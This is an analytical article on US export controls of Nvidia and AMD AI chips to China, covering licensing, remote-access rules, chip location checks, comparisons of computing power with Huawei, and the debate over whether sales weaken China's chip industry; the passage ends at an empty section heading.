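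The committee said that every licence application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low." Yet some of Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts." The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and links to companies under national security sanctions. Mast did not say whether BIS had approved sales to them, so the applications do not prove that either firm received a chip. But they do suggest that an exporter's own rating of diversion risk is a poor substitute for an independent check.

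Records that BIS compiled on May 11 list the licenses as "approved, not shipped," although critics sometimes describe the approved chips as if they were already in China. Kessler told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and AsiaOne later reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. James reported in August that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. BIS has therefore had little chance to find out whether its conditions work on a large scale.

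### Renting chips outside China

Until November 2026, the rules on shipping chips to China left a large gap. A data center in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips and rent them over the internet to a Chinese company. The chips never entered China and did not belong to a Chinese company. They could even be Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell in China. Anyone in China who wanted the best American hardware therefore had reason to rent it abroad rather than buy H200s at home.

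The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim rule to close this gap. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Mast released the license records. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data center or in several that operate as a single system.

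In terms of H200s, the threshold works out as follows:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each
- 2.788 million H800 hours ÷ 758 = 3,678 hours, or about five months, to train DeepSeek-V3, since the H200 calculates as fast as the H800
- 95 servers × 100 agents = about 9,500 AI agents of the kind in the earlier example, because an H200 server has room for about 100

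BIS mainly wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented American chips, and the threshold suits that purpose. Five months is a long time to train one model, and the largest models need far more computing than V3. But the threshold is much too high to affect a typical military rental. A PLA laboratory that needed 16 chips would use about 2% of what the threshold allows. To stop that rental, officials would have to rely on the older restrictions on military users, and the data center would have to know who its customer was.

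The rule does not require a license for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that these systems do not pose the same security threat. That is reasonable, but the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day. A data center that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what its customers are running as well as who they are.

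The rule also addresses physical smuggling. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. BIS suggests that some of their arrangements were already illegal before the rule, a claim Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

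If a Chinese cloud company rents H200s located in China to a customer in Beijing, officials still depend on the January rule's screening conditions. A deal like the PLA logistics force's rental of GPU time can look like any other cloud contract until someone identifies the customer.

The interim rule tightened BIS's control over rented chips, but it also removed the control-list entry for AI model weights, which had given BIS one legal tool for controlling models. The Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025 as part of a broader rule that the government never enforced.

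### What a location check could verify

Some lawmakers want AI chips to report their location, an idea behind the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server.

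A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a location check but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Beijing could not pass for one in Texas unless somebody extracted its secret key. The check would help officials find chips that dealers had sold to a data center in Southeast Asia and then moved to China. A chip that stopped responding would also give officials a reason to inspect, although a broken chip or a disconnected network would look the same.

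The check would be much less useful for an H200 that BIS has licensed for Tencent, because that chip is allowed to be in China. It might reveal a move to a distant city if trusted servers were close enough to measure the difference, but it would probably miss a sale to a military laboratory across town. If the laboratory rented the chip instead, the chip would pass every check while doing military work, because it would not have moved. A chip's location also cannot reveal who later downloads a model that the chip helped to train.

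Officials would need other tools to learn what a chip is doing. With a meter inside the chip that counts its calculations, they could detect a training run much larger than the buyer had declared. Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for calculations, memory use and traffic between chips, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. No one has yet built a working prototype of a secure meter. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough chips had them.

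Software can also guess the type of work from a data center's electricity use and network traffic. In tests with cooperative operators, it recognized AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work, as a military user would have reason to do. A more basic problem is that a model that detects warships in satellite images does much the same arithmetic as one that sorts holiday photographs. Even if a meter measured the amount of computing precisely, officials would still need customer records, contracts or an informant to learn what it was for.

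## How much does the total number of chips matter?

The January 2026 rule limits the performance of each chip, regardless of how many a buyer acquires. An H200 does 8-bit arithmetic at 44% of the speed of a B200, which the rule keeps out of China. The roughly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 could do about as many 8-bit calculations per second as 390,000 B200s. The rule also caps quantity, but the cap is based on a chip's US sales, which have little to do with what a Chinese buyer could do with the chips.

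### Counting in H100-equivalents

Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the method: divide a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, substitutes 16-bit speed if a chip cannot work with 8-bit numbers. On the figures given earlier, one chip counts as:

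- H20: 296 ÷ 1,979 = 0.15 H100e
- Ascend 950DT: 1,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.51 H100e
- H200: 1,979 ÷ 1,979 = 1 H100e
- B200: 4,500 ÷ 1,979 = 2.27 H100e

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, or two million H100e, by January 2026. That is about as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The approved chips come to between 880,000 and 890,000 H100e. They include some of AMD's MI325Xs, each worth about 1.3 H100e, and the total assumes that approvals for these stayed within the roughly 29,600 that IFP estimated the cap would let AMD send to China.

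Like TPP, H100-equivalents leave out memory, so they understate what chips such as the H20 can do at inference. The million or so H20s in China by April 2025 count as only 150,000 H100-equivalents, but they can read their memory as fast as 1.2 million H100s.

### Compared with China's own output

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia this year. The full Epoch AI report projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. BIS has approved chip sales to China almost exactly equal to one year of Huawei's output.

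Older figures make Huawei look much weaker. The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was 200,000 Huawei chips, but Epoch AI now puts that year's production at 800,000. Part of the difference may come from what counts as Chinese production, because a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea.

Memory is also the main uncertainty for 2026. China's largest chip foundry, SMIC, could make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. But Huawei cannot get enough of the fast memory that goes beside each processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 950PRs with slower memory and 430,000 older 910Cs with foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. The rest would be about 320,000 950DTs, only 240,000 of them with fast memory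 made in China.

The importance of the American chips depends on how many of these one counts as China's own:

| Chips counted as China's output in 2026 | H100e | Approved chips as a multiple of this | Two million H200s as a multiple of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DTs with Chinese fast memory | about 120,000 | 7.3 | 17 |
| Those plus the 950PRs | about 500,000 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| All Huawei chips, central estimate | 880,000 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
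| All Huawei chips, high estimate | about 1.4 million | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The high estimate uses the top of Epoch AI's range, where Huawei's output reaches 6% of Nvidia's. IFP wrote in March that a million exported chips would give Chinese laboratories about four times what China could make in 2026. That implies Chinese output of around 250,000 H100e, which falls between the first two rows of the table.

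The central estimate seems the fairest for 2026, since a chip with smuggled memory works as well as any other. It leaves out Chinese companies other than Huawei because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not track them. The lower rows become less relevant for later years, because Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out during 2026. With only Chinese-made fast memory, Huawei would reach about a million H100e a year in 2028.

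Very large sales would give China the equivalent of several years of its own production at once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would exceed what it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. BIS has approved less than a third of that number.

### Compared with what each country already has

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) reports that the world's AI chips totaled about 20 million H100e in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Applied to the world total, those shares give the United States about 14.4 million H100e and China about 2 million.

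On these figures, the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Delivering all the approved chips would reduce that to five times, and delivering two million H200s would reduce it to 3.6 times. The approved chips would increase China's computing power by 44%, but they equal only 6% of America's.

China's stock of AI chips is hard to measure because much of it is smuggled. To estimate how many chips were smuggled, Epoch AI combined allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains with evidence of resale inside China. Its median estimate was 660,000 H100e through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If China's other chips amount to about 1.3 million H100e, that range means the approved chips would add between 30% and 55% to its stock.

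The true amount could be near the top of that range or beyond it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At an H100's power draw, that would be about one million chips if the figure covers whole data centers, or two million if it covers only the chips.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast that their access to foreign clouds would grow from about a million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out a month before BIS restricted such rentals, so the 2027 figure may now be too high. The forecast still suggests that rented chips were at least as important to China as licensed chips.

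One round of sales would not narrow the gap for long. Nvidia is expected to make 880,000 H100e every two weeks in 2026. According to Epoch AI data reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the United States took 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, more than its average since 2022. The sales would be a modest change to America's lead but a large one to what China can do in absolute terms, so how much they matter depends partly on which of these is the worry.

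### Why a million chips are not one big computer

National totals count chips that belong to rival companies and sit in many buildings. That hardly matters for inference, but a large training run needs connected chips, and the connections get slower as a cluster grows. Epoch AI notes that each chip in a rack of 72 Blackwell chips can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in the rack, but only 100 gigabytes per second to chips outside it. An H200 cluster has only eight chips on each fast network, so it has to start using the slower network at a much smaller size.

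Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by putting more of them on one fast network. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes planned clusters of 15,488 chips. However, Huawei cannot give thousands of chips full-speed access to one another at once. Messages between distant chips pass through shared connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how much congestion slows these messages.

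Large clusters also break down often. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 20,000 chips would lose about 11 a day, while a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 55, or one every 26 minutes. Operators save their progress so they can restart after a failure, but they lose some work each time.

Poor software wastes more of Huawei's computing power than of Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If Meituan is right, the software problem is shrinking. For now, an H200 is probably more useful to a Chinese developer than one H100e of Huawei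 chips, so the table above likely understates what the sales would add.

Electricity is the weakest of these limits in mainland China. A data center draws roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone, so 880,000 H200s would need about 1.2 gigawatts. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes China's huge expansion of power generation as a way to narrow the AI gap. In Hong Kong, companies can keep the H200s that Beijing bars from the mainland, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that the city lacks the power to run them. One company's allowance of 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts.

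### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Satellite images give a more concrete idea of how far behind China's largest AI sites are. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) studies a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest in the country. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on and around each building, estimated how much heat those units could remove, and inferred how much power the servers could use. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before that building opened.

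By this estimate, Horinger has about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity if the Colossus 2 figure is right.

Licensed sales could change this quickly. Tencent's 150,000 approved chips would give a site nearly twice Horinger's computing power. All the approved chips together would provide about three quarters of Colossus 2's. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach only 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

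Horinger also shows that China's own chips are less power-efficient than the H200. Servers using the Chinese chips draw about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, not counting cooling, while an H200 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

### Does each chip for China cost America a better one?

IFP's March study examined whether sales to China would meet the January rule's condition that they not reduce the supply for American customers. It found weak evidence that selling H200s already in stock would reduce that supply. Nvidia had reported a stock of 700,000 in late 2025, and worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen to 23,000 in the last quarter of that year. Making new H200s was more likely to reduce the supply, because they compete with better chips for processors, packaging and memory, all of which were scarce.

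The study's main calculation concerns memory. An H200 uses six stacks of a type called HBM3E, and a B200 uses eight of the same stacks. IFP assumes that the supply of these stacks is fixed:

- 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, the number of B200s that Nvidia cannot make for each H200 it makes
- 100,000 × 0.75 = 75,000 B200s delayed by 100,000 H200s
- (0.75 × 4,500) ÷ 1,979 = 1.7, the processing performance forgone for each unit that China gains

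Moolenaar had raised the same problem in January, in the *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages and Export Licensing* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

IFP describes its results as the maximum trade-off, which shrinks in proportion to the share of memory that comes from extra production. If half the memory for the H200s came from extra production, 100,000 of them would delay 37,500 B200s, and the United States would forgo 0.85 times what China gained. The US loss would equal China's gain if the share were about 41%. If memory makers could meet all the new demand, Nvidia would not have to delay any B200s.

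The result also depends on memory being the scarcest part. A B200 contains two large processor dies, and an H200 contains one. If dies were scarcest instead, each H200 would displace about half a B200, and the performance forgone would fall to roughly 1.1 times China's gain.

The assumption that supply is fixed is nearly correct for 2026 but less safe for later sales. All three major makers of this memory had sold their output for the year, and two were building factories that would not reach mass production until at least 2027. Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to its newest chips in March while it waited for Beijing's approval.

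But most of the approved chips needed no new production. By early March Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s on top of its stock of 700,000. If it had kept that stock for China, an order for 880,000 would require only 180,000 new chips, which would delay at most 135,000 B200s. An order for two million would require 1.3 million new chips and delay up to 975,000 B200s, although IFP calculated that the rule's cap would limit exports to about a million.

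### Who would get the extra chips?

The PLA benefits from a larger national total only if some of the chips are used for military work or help train a model it uses. Chinese companies buy most AI chips with their own money and decide what to run on them, but the state strongly influences where they build data centers. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the state's "East Data, West Compute" program plans data centers across the country and aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaflops by 2025.

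Beijing also decides which companies may import H200s. It let two internet companies, ByteDance and Tencent, import about 10,000 each and held back the rest of their allowances to support Chinese chipmakers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). This is only one decision, however, and it does not show what the companies did with any older chips that the H200s replaced.

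China is short of AI chips, and Huawei has postponed selling its own abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. But the PLA's known orders are small enough for the government to fill first, so additional H200s would go mostly to commercial buyers. A larger national supply would matter more for an unusually big military project, or in a war, when Beijing could requisition any data center on the mainland.

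The case for an indirect benefit is stronger. Even in the United States, the leading AI laboratories do not use most of the computing power, so much of what China imports would probably run shopping, video and cloud services. But a tenth of the approved chips, or 88,000 H200s, could repeat the final training run for Llama 3.1 405B in about 15 days. The PLA could use the resulting model if the developer published it.

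So far, few of the approved chips are known to have arrived. The two deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent totaled about 20,000 chips, and other large internet companies later received similar batches. Nvidia's revenue suggests a higher total. Its $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter ending October 25 would pay for about 89,000 H200s at the $27,000 price reportedly offered to Chinese buyers. That would be a tenth of the approved number and provide roughly as much computing power as Horinger has, though some of the chips may still be in Hong Kong.

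## Does selling weaker chips hold back China's own chip industry?

Defenders of the sales argue that refusing to sell would help China more in the long run, because Nvidia's Chinese customers would turn to Huawei and make it a serious rival. Their argument depends largely on Chinese companies buying American chips instead of Huawei's. If a company does that, China gains little computing power and Huawei loses a sale, but if it buys both, China gains the American chip's full performance and Huawei loses nothing.

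### The case for selling

Jensen Huang made his fullest case for selling chips to China in April 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose host, Dwarkesh Patel, disagreed with most of it. Huang's main concern was software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and over time they build up code and tools that are hard to move to another company's chips. Huang compared CUDA with x86 and Arm, two processor designs that have proved very hard to replace. He said that half the world's AI developers are in China and that the United States should not give them up.

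Those developers also affect which chips people buy elsewhere, because they publish many of the open models that companies around the world download. Huang said these models currently run best on Nvidia's hardware. If DeepSeek and others designed them for Huawei's chips first, a buyer in India or the Middle East would have a reason to choose Huawei too. Huang called that "a horrible outcome for our nation."

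The Trump administration put more emphasis on Huawei's sales. Designing a chip costs about the same however many are sold, so a company that sells more can spend more on research, and its factories also improve as they make more chips. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said in July 2025 that the United States was keeping its latest chips from China but could use the H20 to stop Huawei from gaining market share, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC the same day that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology.

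Huang also argued in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* that sales abroad bring revenue, taxes and jobs to the United States. China supplied 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. By October 2025, Huang was complaining that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, Fortune (2025) reported. The economic argument was stronger when Nvidia could easily make more chips. With memory sold out for 2026, a newly made H200 for China largely replaces a chip that Nvidia could have sold to someone else. Selling old stock that other customers no longer want still brings in extra money.

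Huang said in December 2025 that American companies should have "the best and the most and first" (Fortune, 2025), so he does not argue for selling China everything.

President Trump decided that month to allow H200 sales, reportedly because he had concluded that the risk was lower when Huawei already offered comparable systems. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) attributes this account to a person familiar with the discussions. Officials had considered options ranging from selling no AI chips to selling enough to overwhelm Huawei.

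### Did Huawei match Nvidia's best system?

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that joins 384 of its 910C chips, impressed the White House. Officials found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which joins 72 Blackwell chips, according to a Bloomberg report. Four days after Trump's announcement, Moolenaar quoted that report in a letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on the CCP published.

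On paper, Huawei's system is faster than Nvidia's. It performs about 300 petaflops at 16 bits, compared with 180 for Nvidia's, and has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System* (2025). But as Moolenaar replied, Huawei's system needs more than five times as many chips. It also draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's, so it uses about 2.3 times as much electricity for each calculation.

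Comparing the systems on 16-bit numbers also favors Huawei. A Blackwell chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the 910C cannot use the 8-bit format. A developer who trains models in that format could get about 360 petaflops from Nvidia's system, more than Huawei's can deliver in any floating-point format used for training.

Connecting so many chips is still an achievement. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) credits Huawei with an advantage in the design of the whole system, including its networking and software. The chips communicate entirely over optical links, with 14 transceivers for each chip. Huawei has to buy and power all of these transceivers, but the extra expense and electricity are worthwhile for a company that cannot get better chips.

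The comparison between two systems also leaves out how many of them Huawei can build. According to the reports Moolenaar cited, officials expected Huawei's capacity for the 910C to reach "a few million" in 2026. Epoch AI's central estimate for the year is 430,000. If Huawei put all of those into CloudMatrix systems, the result would be:

- 430,000 ÷ 384 = about 1,120 systems
- 1,120 × 300 = 336,000 petaflops
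- 336,000 ÷ 180 = about 1,870 NVL72s, which contain 134,000 Blackwell chips

Nvidia is expected to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, so 134,000 is about 2% of its output. McGuire similarly concluded in December 2025 that Huawei would have made fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, even on assumptions he considered very generous to the company, while Nvidia would have made almost 300,000 comparable ones.

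McGuire was less convincing when he argued that Huawei's chips were getting worse. He relied on total processing performance, which favors the 910C because it computes with longer numbers. The newer 950DT also has 25% more memory bandwidth than the 910C.

### Does an American chip replace a Chinese one?

Huang had said that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were much better, and also that China would do the same things without Nvidia. Patel asked him how both claims could be true. Huang replied that people who lack a better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Chinese companies buy from Huawei, but it also implies that they could do more with Nvidia's chips. The more Nvidia's chips outperform Huawei's, the more customers Nvidia can win, and the more each sale adds to what China can do.

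China's chip shortage further weakens the case for selling. If exporters had delivered every chip that BIS approved, Chinese buyers would still have received over a million fewer than they had reportedly ordered, and many would presumably have kept buying whatever Huawei could supply. So Huawei would have lost few sales, while China would have gained nearly the full computing power of the American chips.

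Orders can exaggerate demand, because companies that expect rationing ask for more than they need. But Moolenaar's letter cites a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Beijing was rationing SMIC's output to give Huawei priority. A company whose output is being rationed has too few chips to sell, so losing some customers would not hurt it much.

To take a large share of Huawei's sales, Nvidia would have to sell so many chips that Chinese companies no longer wanted Huawei's as well. Flooding the market this way might hurt Huawei badly, but it would also add more to China's computing power than any other policy. Trump chose a more limited option. Small sales avoid most of that risk but also do little harm to Huawei.

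Huang answered that China already has enough computing power for anything Americans worry about. He said its plentiful electricity lets it make up for weaker chips by running more of them. He also said that the United States has 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with his description of China's as "enormous." According to Epoch AI's figures, the American lead is about seven times. Cheap electricity lets a data center run inefficient chips, but it does not help Huawei make more of them. Moolenaar quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints."

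Patel also argued that more computing power matters at every level, because a million copies of a model that can find security flaws in software are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang objected that the same reasoning would apply to ordinary processors, memory or even electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States already restricts technology for making the most advanced memory.

The shortage weakens the argument about Huawei's sales more than the argument about its software. A developer who can get Nvidia's chips has less reason to rewrite its code for Huawei's, and Huawei's software improves more slowly when fewer people use it. That slower improvement could matter in five years even if Huawei sells every chip it makes today.

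But McGuire describes how selling American chips to China might speed up the foreign competition that Huang wants to prevent. Huawei has few chips for customers abroad because Chinese companies take almost everything it makes. If American chips eased the shortage in China, Chinese cloud companies could put Huawei's chips in data centers overseas.

### How Beijing responded

Beijing has made much of the decision about which chips Chinese companies buy, while the case for selling depends on the companies deciding for themselves. Beijing had raised security concerns about the H20 before Trump announced the H200 decision. Four days after that announcement, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips," and suggested that they wanted independence in semiconductors, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Sacks, who had backed the plan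 to compete with Huawei in China, now sounded unsure that it would work.

McGuire argued that China was so short of computing power that it had almost certainly turned down the H20 to get a better offer. The H200 was a better offer, yet Beijing held most of those back as well. Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At the reported price of $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the latest quarter. China may be holding out for Blackwell chips, but if so, it is giving up a lot of computing power while it waits.

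Chinese commentators had been arguing over whether to buy the H200 to speed up AI development now or refuse it to build up domestic suppliers, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. In July 2026 Beijing compromised by telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

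*Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working toward self-sufficiency. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output, including the 950 series and the 910C, to equal 880,000 H100s. Even 200,000 H200s would be less than a quarter of that. They would be very useful for training but would still leave most of the market to Chinese suppliers. Washington had hoped to keep China dependent on American chips, but this arrangement lets China use them where its own are weakest while still protecting Huawei's market.

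DeepSeek's experience suggests the same division of work. It failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips in 2025, which supports Huang's view that Nvidia's platform is hard to leave. But in December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. According to TechNode, it also published the code it uses to run models on Huawei's chips. That should make it cheaper for other companies to switch. DeepSeek, one of China's best AI developers, has therefore reduced its dependence on Nvidia, at least for inference.

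Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from the H200 purchases. In *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI*, Li (2026) took Beijing's July decision as a sign of how much Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia's software. A month later, James reported that Chinese chips had already captured the market and that the H200 had come too late for Nvidia. Li seems right that developers still rely on Nvidia's software for training, but that does not mean Nvidia can win back lost sales.

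American companies have switched between chips too. Patel noted that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang said this takes a lot of work. That is probably true, but Chinese companies have a stronger reason to do it because the US or Chinese government could cut off their supply. Patel also mentioned that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China, yet Chinese carmakers and phone makers still became dominant. Huang replied that programmers can't switch chips as easily as drivers can switch car brands.

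In public, the Chinese government says that American restrictions are the problem. In July 2026, Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, responded to reports that the Senate would add three export-control bills to its annual defense bill by telling the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" and to respect free trade and the market, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. This seems to conflict with Beijing's own limits on what those companies may import. The two positions would be easier to reconcile if Beijing's main worry is chipmaking equipment, which the proposed American measures also cover and which China cannot easily replace.

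### Chip controls and tool controls

Huang told Patel that the controls "accelerated their chip industry." As evidence, he said Huawei had just had a record year, several other Chinese chip companies had gone public, and Nvidia had lost most of its Chinese market. Patel accepted all of this. These facts are good evidence that the controls moved Chinese customers to Chinese suppliers, but weaker evidence that they increased the number of chips those suppliers could make.

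Huawei started competing with Nvidia before the 2022 controls, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips freely. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was already making Huawei's first Ascend 910 chips in 2020, when the first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using TSMC's factories.

The offer of better American chips has not obviously reduced Beijing's determination either. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies, and in October he called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors. FDD (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that in December 2025, the month Trump offered the H200, Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion in new chip subsidies, on top of an estimated $145 billion in earlier support.

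Money and demand can increase chip production only if factories have the equipment they need. McGuire argues that American and allied limits on chipmaking tools have kept SMIC at 7 nanometers, a process Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. A more advanced process fits more circuits into the same area and uses less power for each calculation. The United States also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

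Huang insisted China has plenty of processors and memory, but the memory he named, HBM2, is an older, slower type. He seems to be right about processors but wrong about memory, which remains the main limit on Huawei's output.

If the United States had restricted only chipmaking tools, Chinese developers would have had far more computing power, while Huawei would have had fewer customers and the same trouble making chips. If it had restricted only chips, Huawei would have had a protected market and the machines to supply it, the combination most likely to produce a strong competitor. The tool and memory controls therefore probably do more to limit Chinese production, while the chip controls do more to limit what Chinese developers can use in the meantime.

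The evidence does not allow a clean measurement of either effect. The first controls, in October 2022, covered both chips and chipmaking equipment, so their effects are hard to separate. Huawei then obtained nearly three million processors that TSMC made for it illicitly in 2023 and 2024, so its early sales are a poor measure of what Chinese factories could do. Huang said that similar policies had driven American telecommunications companies out of most of the world. But he did not show that policy was the cause, or that a few large customers choosing network equipment behave like millions of programmers choosing a platform.

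People who favor selling chips to China can still accept that controls on chipmaking tools are important. The United States could sell China H200s while refusing to sell it the machines to make similar chips. This position is more consistent than claiming that controls only make China stronger, but the sales would still immediately increase China's computing power.

### What the gap between AI models can show

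Chinese AI models are close behind American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

Huang treats China's progress as evidence that good researchers and better algorithms can make up for limited hardware. If so, selling China more chips might change little. But according to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Even a short lead can be useful. Patel's example was Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws. Anthropic gave American companies early access so that they could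 fix their software before a wider release. That early access would have been of little use if a Chinese developer had released a similar model first.

The gap cannot show whether chip controls work, because Chinese developers have used more than Chinese chips. They have also bought H800s and H20s legally, rented American chips abroad, and obtained smuggled ones. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. A small gap could mean that chips matter less than the critics think, or that Chinese developers got more of them than the rules were meant to allow.

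Some Chinese developers have also learned directly from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This can take much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale." One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that the official is right, the gap depends on how well American companies protect their models as well as on how many chips China has.

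Benchmarks also measure how good a model is, not how many copies of it a country can run. If China matched the best American model tomorrow, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies on its larger stock of chips. A better test of the controls would be whether a company can train a leading model entirely on Chinese chips, without distillation. Zhipu and Meituan both say they have trained large models on Chinese chips, but that does not show they did so without distillation, and a developer that has distilled an American model has little reason to admit it.

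## How has the House Select Committee on China judged the risk?

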